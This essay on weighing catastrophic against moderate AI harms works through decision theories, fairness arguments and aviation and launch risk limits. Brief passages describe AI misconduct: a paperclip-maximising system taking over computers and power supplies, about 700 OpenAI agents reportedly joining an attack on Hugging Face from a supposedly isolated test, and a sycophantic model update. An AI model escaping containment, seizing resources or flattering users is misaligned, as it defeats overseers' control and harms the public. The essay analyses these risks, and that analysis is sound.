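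The economist Graciela Chichilnisky starts from axioms, in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000). She objects that ordinary expected utility is insensitive to rare events. If someone prefers one option to another, there is always some probability so small that changes in events rarer than that can't reverse the preference. Her axioms require a ranking to respond to rare events and to frequent ones, so that neither can dictate the result. The rules that satisfy them have two parts, an ordinary expected utility and a term for extremes that doesn't shrink as their probability falls. A rough version for a company would be

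adjusted loss = (1 − w) × expected loss + w × worst possible loss

With a w of 1 in 10,000, the worst possible loss of $10 trillion adds $1 billion to the $500 million of expected loss. The company would still release the model, but would gain little by making it safer. A safeguard that cut the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion would remove almost $100 million of expected loss but none of the $1 billion, which would remain unless a safeguard made a pandemic impossible.

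### Maximin when nobody knows the odds

Under maximin, the company ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing the model is a pandemic, while refusing loses $2 billion of benefits. The company therefore refuses, even if the chance of a pandemic is one in a trillion.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks when regulators should decide this way. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, is concerned with situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions that together make maximin reasonable:

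- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- The person choosing cares very little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner, who based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions, added that the worst case must be realistic. He gives the example of a choice between two offers. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

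Rawls's second condition for using maximin, that the gains given up be negligible, is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If the gains were negligible, maximin would be trivial advice. He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because the objection relies on probabilities that are missing. But he thinks regulators are rarely in complete ignorance and can usually give a range of probabilities.

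A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make the decision. On expected loss, the four-risk model is worth releasing as long as the chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 6,250. If experts put that chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, release is justified across the whole range. If the range extends to 1 in 1,000, it includes chances on both sides of the threshold, and expected loss can't settle the decision. Sunstein would then ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the company gives up by avoiding it. He suggests that regulators might reject maximin for a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. In the pandemic case, the worst loss is 5,000 times the yearly benefit, which makes maximin much more attractive.

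Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad idea for regulation but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. Two are a worst case that is fairly likely and one so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters, and conventional cost–benefit analysis may already be enough to justify avoiding both. The other two are unknown probabilities and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more probable than usual. Sunstein also warns that a regulator who looks only at the worst case would give up any small or unknown chance that a technology produces a "miracle".

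### When extreme losses stay likely

The four-risk example shows how a fat tail works. The bad advice, the cyberattack and the pandemic each add $100 million to the expected loss, because the probability falls as fast as the loss grows. A $100 trillion disaster with a 1 in a million chance would add another $100 million, and if the list continued this way forever, the expected loss would be infinite.

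The economist Martin Weitzman applied this idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that the expected harm from extreme warming can be infinite, in which case a cost–benefit analysis would justify giving up almost anything to prevent it. The result requires that limited data leave extreme outcomes with fat-tailed probabilities, and that people's welfare fall without limit as consumption approaches zero.

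The harm becomes finite if an analyst caps how bad the worst outcome can be, for example by assigning a value to human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. William Nordhaus and other critics replied that Weitzman's conditions hold only in limited circumstances. The result is best read as a warning that the conclusion of a catastrophic risk analysis may depend on an assumption about the most extreme outcomes, for which there are no observations.

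### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm can deserve extra weight even if the decision-maker isn't risk-averse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an option people can reverse has additional value when they expect to learn more. For example, delaying a reservoir by a year lets people use what they learn in that time to decide whether to flood the valley, which they couldn't later restore.

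An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. As assumed earlier, there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case using it costs society a net $8.4 billion a year. If the danger would become clear after one year, and people would otherwise use the model for nine more, the ability to switch it off is worth 1% of nine times $8.4 billion, or about $756 million. Publishing the weights would have to bring more than that in extra benefits to be worthwhile.

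This calculation uses only expected values, so someone who gives rare harms no extra weight can accept it. It also applies to some of the harms caused by caution. A company can reverse a decision to withhold a medical model, but it cannot undo the deaths caused by the delay. The argument favours delay mainly where waiting does little harm, new information is likely and the possible harm from deployment is large and permanent.

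### Tiny probabilities that dominate every decision

Giving large losses extra weight worsens an old difficulty with expected value, which is that even a tiny chance of an enormous loss can affect a decision. About eight billion people are alive today. If each death counts equally, a chance of human extinction below 1 in 8 billion amounts to less than one expected death, and a company can reasonably disregard it. If the company raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, this cut-off falls to about 1 in 770 billion, and with a power of 2 it falls to 1 in 64 quintillion.

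If future generations count, a tiny chance of extinction can dominate a decision even without extra weight. Suppose extinction would prevent ten quadrillion future lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it then equals 10,000 expected lost lives, which outweighs most other effects of a chatbot. A critic could block even a spam filter by claiming that it might, with that probability, set off a chain of events that ends humanity. Its maker could reply that it has an equally small chance of saving humanity. Decisions would then depend on invented probabilities, and harms such as fraud and bad advice from a chatbot would hardly count.

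Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is to avoid. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

They note that the same argument works for harms. A 99.9% chance that 100 people die seems worse than the certain death of ten, and a 99.8% chance that 1,000 die seems worse still. After about 13,800 such steps, the chance is down to one in a million, and the conclusion is that a one-in-a-million chance of some enormous number of deaths is worse than ten certain deaths. More steps can make the chance as small as one likes.

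Every theory therefore has one of three unattractive results. A "reckless" theory leads to the conclusion. A "timid" theory blocks the argument at some step, which implies that a slight change in probability can matter more than any increase in the number of victims. A non-transitive theory allows A to be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

A ceiling on badness is an example of timidity. If a committee treats every disaster that kills a billion people or more as equally bad, it would prefer a risk of killing all eight billion to a slightly higher risk of killing one billion. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such ceilings for harms, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A ceiling on total harm would also make today's decision depend on distant events that nobody can influence, because earlier disasters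 might already have brought the total closer to the ceiling. Buchak's rule doesn't help either, because it changes the weight of a tiny probability without reducing it to zero, so a large enough stake still dominates.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research with a minute chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. He admits that choosing the research seems absurd but thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that people who reject fanaticism may have to let events in ancient Egypt affect their decisions. He also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, citing jurors who were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as 1 in a million.

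The arguments for fanaticism have problems of their own. Several rely on separability, the principle that uncertainty about distant places shouldn't affect a choice that can't affect those places. Others also rely on stochastic dominance, under which an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that these two principles contradict each other once an option can have infinitely many outcomes. A committee can reasonably hesitate to block a useful product on the basis of an argument that uses both.

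### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes the simpler approach of treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Regulators use it too, and Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, calls cut-offs for small risks a widespread feature of American risk regulation.

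The main objection is that the result depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, the company in the example has to count its 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic. But if the biology team lists 20 pathogens separately, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, every item falls below the cut-off. The assessment then leaves out $100 million of expected loss, although the danger is the same. A company that wanted a lower risk estimate could get one just by writing a more detailed list. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable states depends on how the outcomes are divided.

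Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix they call tail discounting. The company sorts all outcomes by how bad they are and ignores only the best one-in-a-million share and the worst one-in-a-million share, except to break ties. The 20 pathogens then keep nine-tenths of their weight, or $90 million, however many lines they take up in the report. This is almost the reverse of conditional value at risk, which counts only the worst share of outcomes.

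The repaired rule still treats nearly equal risks very differently. A 1-in-900,000 chance of killing everyone counts, at least in part, while a 1-in-1.1-million chance carries no weight, so even a little extra fraud outweighs it. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise versions of the rule, including tail discounting, either lead back to fanatical verdicts or produce circular preferences, where A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't solve the problem. A cut-off can still be a sensible way for a busy committee to save time, provided that the committee groups related dangers before applying it.

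### What people say they want

Regulators often defend steep F–N limits by appealing to public opinion. TU Delft says the steeper line reflects public aversion to large numbers of deaths at once, and gives the example that people may see 1,000 deaths in one explosion differently from 1,000 separate traffic deaths. But when Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of this aversion in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), they found more evidence against it than for it when the total number of deaths was the same.

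Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes had found a similar result for London in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995). People were willing to pay more to prevent a death on the Underground than on the roads, but the possibility of many deaths in one accident didn't explain the difference. They cared more about factors such as having no control over the danger. News coverage and public anger after a disaster may therefore be a poor guide to what people would choose beforehand.

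These studies mostly concern accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people, and attitudes to human extinction may be different. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills most of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only a minority thought that more is lost between the second outcome and the third than between the first and the second. When participants were asked to assume that the future would otherwise be extremely good, most did. The answers therefore depend on whether people have the lost future in mind, and the results of a survey that doesn't mention it may reflect what they overlooked.

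## The case for giving frequent moderate harms equal weight

Supporters of equal weight weigh risks by expected harm and add no extra weight for the size of a disaster. If the pandemic and the bad medical advice in the four-risk example cause harm only through deaths, and the company counts each death as a $10 million loss, each risk comes to ten expected deaths a year. Supporters would therefore value preventing the pandemic as much as preventing the bad advice.

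A company that gives both kinds of harm equal weight can still spend more on one than the other. If screening biology requests prevents more expected deaths per dollar than improving medical answers, the company should do the screening first. Supporters object when a company skips cheap improvements in medical advice because a pandemic is more frightening.

They also point out that the ten deaths from bad advice are already happening, while the pandemic estimate may be wrong by a factor of 100. A company that changes how its chatbot answers questions about drug doses can see whether fewer people come to harm. It can't check a pandemic safeguard this way, because the next year will almost certainly pass without a pandemic whether or not the safeguard works. Moderate harms also fall on people who can complain and sometimes get compensation, such as a rejected job applicant or a pensioner who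 has lost money to a scam.

They complain that the release decision itself neglects moderate harms. If only catastrophic risks can stop a launch, moderate harms have no weight in that decision, however many people they affect. Most developers' frameworks concentrate on severe risks, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in its framework in 2025. But this focus doesn't mean that companies handle catastrophic risks well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 safety index, in which no company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks.

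### What incident databases can count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Grey and Segerie report that it contains more than 1,000 cases, including car crashes, biased hiring and lending, and leaks of personal data. They estimate that such individual and local harms affect from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the database takes its incidents from news reports, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. Suppose one in 100 victims of the 200,000 thefts in the four-risk example realises that a chatbot wrote the scam message, and one in 100 of those cases reaches the news. The database would then contain only 20 cases, and it might combine them into a single entry, because one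 incident can have one victim or 10,000.

A database of this kind can show that a type of harm occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is, because the database doesn't record how often people used the system without trouble. A rising count may mean more harm, more users or more interest from journalists. The database also misses harm to people who never learn that software rejected them, and gradual changes such as a loss of trust in the news. It can't establish the probability of an extreme catastrophe, since none has happened.

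Other figures cover more people but are weaker evidence of what AI caused. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that consumers lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, but that total includes scams that didn't involve AI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people a small change in the model could affect, but not how many the chatbot harmed or helped.

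Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report certain serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limitations in this requirement and warns that incidents may go unreported. Its examples from 2026 include the RubyGems incident in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The evidence therefore supports the claim that everyday harms are widespread, but it doesn't give a release committee a reliable total to compare with a pandemic estimate.

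### When fairness makes large accidents more likely

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that giving catastrophes extra weight conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally among individuals. The proof assumes that one person's death doesn't make another's more or less likely.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, start from two people whose chances of dying are 1/2 and 1/4. A regulator who wants to treat them equally could give each a chance of 3/8. If the risks are independent both before and after the change, the probabilities are:

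| Outcome | Risks of 1/2 and 1/4 | Risks of 3/8 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 24/64 | 25/64 |
| One person dies | 32/64 | 30/64 |
| Both die | 8/64 | 9/64 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 either way, but the fairer arrangement makes it more likely that both people die. In general, if p₁ is the larger risk, p₂ the smaller one and δ the amount of risk moved from one person to the other, the chance that both die changes from p₁p₂ to

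(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

The added term is positive as long as δ is smaller than the original gap between the risks. A regulator who wanted above all to avoid double deaths would therefore keep the risks unequal.

Keeney also found that anyone who prefers equal risks must count each additional death as slightly less bad than the one before. Under steep F–N limits, each additional death counts as worse than the one before. Using expected deaths gives every death the same weight, which favours neither equal risks nor the avoidance of large accidents. Keeney's result shows that giving catastrophes extra weight can come at the expense of people who already face high risks, though it doesn't prove that equal weight is right.

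*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), a reply published two years later, tested which preference people have. It compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent risk of 1/N for everyone. With 100 people, the independent risks give a 26% chance that two or more die. Its survey suggested that a majority disliked catastrophes more than they valued equality. But in Rheinberger and Treich's review, only three of the 19 results favour catastrophe aversion, while 13 favour the opposite.

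People sometimes have good reasons to prefer a risk that could kill everyone at once. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four aircraft is defective. If each person takes a different plane, one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that everyone survives, and if the plane is the defective one, none of them is left to grieve.

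Keeney's assumption of independence rarely holds for technology that many people share. If the two people each face a 3/8 risk of death, the chance that both die is 3/8 if they always die together and zero if they never do. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a car navigation system that narrows the gap in safety between good and bad drivers but could contain a bug that causes many cars to crash on the same day. A widely used medical chatbot could likewise reduce differences in access to advice while giving millions of people the same wrong answer. Using several independently developed models might preserve some of the fairness with less risk of a shared failure.

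### Whether small harms add up

Equal weight also assumes that many small losses can outweigh a few grave ones. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon questions this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left.

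Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his view, a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person individually, and no viewer's disappointment compares with an hour of severe pain. Even with a million disappointed viewers, each has only a weak complaint.

Alastair Norcross defends adding up harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997) and concludes that enough headaches can outweigh a death. One of his arguments, like the earlier one for weighing risks, starts from speed limits. Most people accept some extra deaths on American highways so that many drivers can each save a little time.

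He also uses a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than some large number of terrible injuries, and one terrible injury less bad than some larger number of slightly milder ones. If the chain continues down to headaches, enough headaches are worse than the death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Beckstead and Thomas found a similar problem for tiny probabilities.

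A follower of Scanlon can reply that speed limits differ from the transmitter room case. Nobody knows beforehand who will die on the road, and each driver accepts a very small risk in return for faster journeys. Jones, by contrast, is already in pain and gets nothing from the match.

Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) takes a middle position, under which harms add up only if each is serious enough compared with the gravest harm at stake. A harm is serious enough if someone could permissibly spare themselves from it instead of saving a stranger from the gravest harm. Most people would allow someone to save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not to spare themselves a headache. Many people losing their legs can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

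Voorhoeve accepts the awkward consequence that, under this rule, headaches may count when the worst alternative is a sprained wrist but not when someone's life is also threatened. The company's ranking of two minor harms could therefore depend on whether it is also considering a pandemic.

### Fraud and pandemic risk under the three views

Suppose the company in the four-risk example can afford only one safeguard. It can either prevent 200,000 thefts of $1,000 each or remove the 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. The pandemic is uncertain, unlike the harms in the transmitter-room case, so the company must also decide whether to judge people's complaints before or after they know what will happen to them.

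| View | Choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Norcross | Prevent the fraud | A higher value on each death |
| Scanlon, judging complaints after the event | Prevent the pandemic | Nothing about the number of thefts |
| Scanlon, judging complaints beforehand | Prevent the fraud | A group with a much higher pandemic risk |
| Voorhoeve, judging complaints after the event | Prevent the pandemic | Much larger losses for each fraud victim |

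If one death is worth $10 million, then on Norcross's view the thefts are as bad as 20 deaths. The pandemic risk amounts to ten expected deaths, so the company should prevent the fraud. If it valued a death at more than $20 million, it would choose the pandemic safeguard.

If we judge complaints after the event, someone who dies in a pandemic has a far stronger complaint than someone who loses $1,000. Scanlon's approach would then favour the pandemic safeguard even if there were a billion thefts. But it would also favour that safeguard if the chance of a pandemic were one in a trillion, and few people could accept that as a guide to spending.

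The result reverses if complaints are judged before anyone knows who will be harmed. If everyone in a world of eight billion people is equally exposed, each person's yearly chance of dying in the pandemic is 1 in 800 million, an expected loss of about 1.3 cents at $10 million per death. Each person's yearly chance of losing $1,000 to the fraud is 1 in 40,000, an expected loss of 2.5 cents. Everyone therefore has slightly more reason to complain about the fraud.

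Under Voorhoeve's rule, a theft of $1,000 is too small to count against a death. The answer is less clear if the same $200 million comes from 2,000 pensioners who each lose $100,000 in savings and can no longer afford care. Some of those losses might be large enough to count, so a committee applying the rule would need to know how the fraud affected individual victims as well as the total amount stolen.

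The bad medical advice is easier to compare with a pandemic, because both kill people. None of the three views gives a reason to treat deaths from bad advice as less serious than deaths in a pandemic. The case for equal weight is therefore much stronger for deaths and serious injuries than for small financial losses.

### When moderate harms become catastrophic

Moderate harms may also help cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes the damage abruptly. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips might take over computers, factories and power supplies. Each gain would help it make further gains and leave people less able to stop it.

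An accumulative catastrophe needs no superintelligence. It develops in four steps:

1. Many AI systems cause separate, limited problems, such as fraud, false news and job losses.
2. These problems spread through the parts of society connected to them.
3. They make each other worse and weaken society's ability to recover.
4. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

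Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official information, and governments busy with their own crises fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

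If this can happen, a company can't label a harm "moderate" based on its immediate damage alone. The $200 million of fraud in the four-risk example might also reduce trust in banks and public warnings. If that raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion collapse by 1 in 50,000, it would add $200 million of expected loss, doubling the harm from fraud. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the company couldn't confirm or rule out the extra loss.

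Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can become global, but also that societies can absorb a severe shock. The 2040 scenario shows how such a catastrophe could happen, but doesn't establish that it is likely. Kasirzadeh responds to the complaint that the process is too complex to predict by acknowledging the complexity and calling for simulations and for monitoring in each sector, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across banks.

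The argument gives companies a reason to take moderate harms more seriously, but not a reason to give them equal weight. Someone who gives catastrophes extra weight can accept the whole argument and care about fraud because it might contribute to a collapse. A supporter of equal weight would care about the ten deaths from bad medical advice even if they never led to anything worse.

### Resilience instead of uncertain probabilities

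Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of a nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because no comparable measurement could remove the uncertainty.

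Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, its systemic harms are far more important than the catastrophic ones. These systemic harms include entrenched discrimination, job losses, growing inequality, a weaker free press and mass surveillance. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they think these harms are unlikely to become existential. They worry less about attackers than about ordinary organisations using AI for their own advantage.

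They reject basing policy on the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters have neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophes, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are uncertain too. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent misuse, but it might also concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

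Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of their measures would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They also favour competition and openly available models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

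In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to restrictions on releases. The writer Stephen Downes, who disagrees with much of the paper, summarises three objections to extraordinary intervention: it responds to anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal government procedures. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

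Resilience is more useful to governments than to a release committee. Better disease surveillance would reduce the losses from a pandemic whether it came from a laboratory, an AI user or an animal. But a company can't build a surveillance system before it launches a model, and it still has to decide whether to launch. If it ignores the risk of a pandemic because the probability is uncertain, it is in effect treating that probability as zero.

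Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing controls also looks less justified after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026. They had argued that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gave it power over important decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test. The incident wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows that a system can do damage outside the company while still being tested.

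### Correcting harm after release

People who give catastrophes extra weight reply that extinction is irreversible, while a company can correct moderate harms after release. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity couldn't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they say it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence.

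In the four-risk example, a company that discovers and stops the fraud after a month limits the loss to about $17 million instead of $200 million. This is a good reason to worry less about fraud before the release, provided the company monitors the model and acts on what it finds. A supporter of equal weight can agree without giving the pandemic any extra weight, because stopping the fraud early reduces its expected loss.

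Correcting a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but if people die after following a model's medical advice, fixing the model won't bring them back. Each death is as irreversible for the person who dies as a death in a pandemic. Extinction adds the loss of everyone who could have rebuilt or lived afterwards.

The reply is weakest for diffuse social harm. To correct such a harm, someone has to notice it, trace it to its causes and have the power to change them. If local newspapers close because readers get their news from several companies' chatbots, no one company can reverse the change by withdrawing its model. The harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a precedent, eventually improved, but many workers died before the reforms.

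Some diffuse harms also damage the means of correcting them. A society needs trustworthy information to discover that AI is spreading false information, and working democratic institutions to regulate companies that have become too powerful. Kasirzadeh describes this loss of self-correction as part of the path to an accumulative catastrophe. A company can therefore rely on fixing harms after release when it can detect them quickly and stop them by itself, as with a rise in scam messages. It has much less reason to do so for a gradual loss of trust.

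## Whether separate limits keep the total risk acceptable

A company that limits each risk separately can pass every check and still take far more risk than it meant to. Suppose a model has ten independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the company's limit for each is 1 in 1,000. The model passes. But if p₁ to pₙ are the separate probabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

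1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If ten independent risks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% a year and 9.5% over ten years. A board that set the limit for each risk at 1 in 1,000 because it considered that tolerable would be accepting about ten times that risk in total each year.

As with probability cut-offs, a company can meet separate limits by dividing its risks more finely. A 1 in 500 chance of a biological attack exceeds the limit if it is counted as one risk, but not if it is split into two risks of 1 in 1,000.

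### A bound that doesn't need independence

The formula above works only if the risks are independent, and they rarely are. Whatever the connections between them, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between two limits:

largest pᵢ ≤ chance of at least one ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The upper limit is known as Boole's inequality. To see why it holds, imagine a million possible years, with each of the ten catastrophes happening in 1,000 of them. At most 10,000 years, or 1%, can include a catastrophe, and the number is lower if some catastrophes happen in the same year. It can't be lower than 1,000 years, or 0.1%.

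A company can therefore keep the total below 1 in 1,000 by choosing separate limits that add up to 1 in 1,000, such as 1 in 10,000 for each of ten risks. It doesn't need to know how the risks are connected. The limits can differ, and the company should leave part of the total unassigned for unlisted dangers. The method is stricter than necessary when the catastrophes tend to happen together.

The bound also requires each estimate to include every route to the harm, and separate teams can easily miss the routes that pass through another team's subject. Suppose the biology team puts the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 100,000 a year, assuming that nobody steals the model. The security team puts the chance of a theft at 1 in 100. Thieves could remove the biology filters, which would raise the chance of a pandemic to 1 in 1,000. The full estimate is

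0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/50,000

This is twice the biology team's figure, although neither team made a mistake within its own assumptions.

### Shared causes and shared safeguards

Connections between risks affect how many catastrophes happen together as well as whether any happens. The table shows four ways in which ten risks of 1 in 1,000 might be related. In the third, one monitoring system protects against all ten and has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If it fails, each catastrophe has a 9% chance of happening, compared with 1 in 10,000 when it works.

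| Relation between the ten risks | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 1% | None |
| Independent | 1% | 1 in 22,000 |
| One shared monitoring system | 0.7% | 1 in 440 |
| Always in the same year | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Each risk is about 1 in 1,000 in every row, so a company that checks the risks separately would see no difference between the rows. Compared with independent risks, the shared monitoring system makes a year with no catastrophe slightly more likely, but it makes a year with several catastrophes about 50 times more likely. The expected number of catastrophes is about 0.01 in every row, so someone who cares only about that number would be indifferent. But anyone who thinks two simultaneous catastrophes are more than twice as bad as one would want separate safeguards.

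Shared weaknesses also matter when several safeguards protect against the same risk. If two filters each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose a tenth of each filter's misses come from a trick that also defeats the other. Then about 1 in 900 gets through, about 11 times as many as a company would calculate by assuming independence.

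Aircraft engineers have to demonstrate independence before they can multiply probabilities in this way. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how manufacturers can meet its rules for large aircraft, counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two safeguards with an unexamined common weakness therefore count as one, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

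The manufacturer has to look for events that could disable several systems, or a system together with its safeguard. A fire might damage neighbouring equipment, for example, or one faulty sensor might send wrong data to several computers. The FAA also asks manufacturers to consider chains in which several minor failures add up to a catastrophic one. Under the older European guidance in *AMJ 25.1309*, designers should assume that more failures will follow the first on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

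An AI company could apply the same burden of proof to its filters. If two filters share an underlying model or training data, the company would treat them as one safeguard until tests showed that they fail on different requests.

### One limit for a rocket launch

In 2016, American launch rules replaced separate limits with a combined one. The rules measure risk in expected casualties, the average number of members of the public a launch would injure or kill. Expected casualties can be added whether or not the hazards are independent, which avoids the difficulties of combining probabilities.

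According to the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the earlier limit was 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. The new limit is 100 per million for all three together. The old rules therefore indirectly limited the total to 90 per million.

The change makes a difference when one hazard dominates. A launch with 70 expected casualties per million from debris and five from each of the other two hazards, or 80 in total, would have failed under the old rules, while a launch with 30 from each hazard, or 90 in total, would have passed. Both pass under the combined limit. An operator can now offset a worse result on debris with better results on gas and blast (a weighing rule), but a total above the limit still rules out the launch (a veto rule).

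A combined limit isn't necessarily stricter. The FAA raised the permitted total from 90 to 100 expected casualties per million launches and also decided to round results to one significant figure, so a launch with a result of 149 passes because 149 rounds down to 100. The consulting company ACTA objected that the rounding raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that the estimates weren't precise enough to tell 100 from 149. For one flight of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, for example, two accepted methods had given probabilities of failure over Europe and Asia that differed by about 40%.

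The FAA chose 100 per million mainly because the US Air Force and NASA already used it. The Air Force had adopted it after more than 5,000 launches under the older limit. The FAA expected the change to save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million because fewer launches would need special permission.

Someone also has to decide which risks to include in the total. The 2016 rules give launch and re-entry separate limits of 100 per million, so a mission with both can reach 200 per million. ACTA noted that neither limit covers a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed but said the law allows it to license only deliberate re-entries. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, still combines the same three hazards and leaves any other hazard for the agency to determine.

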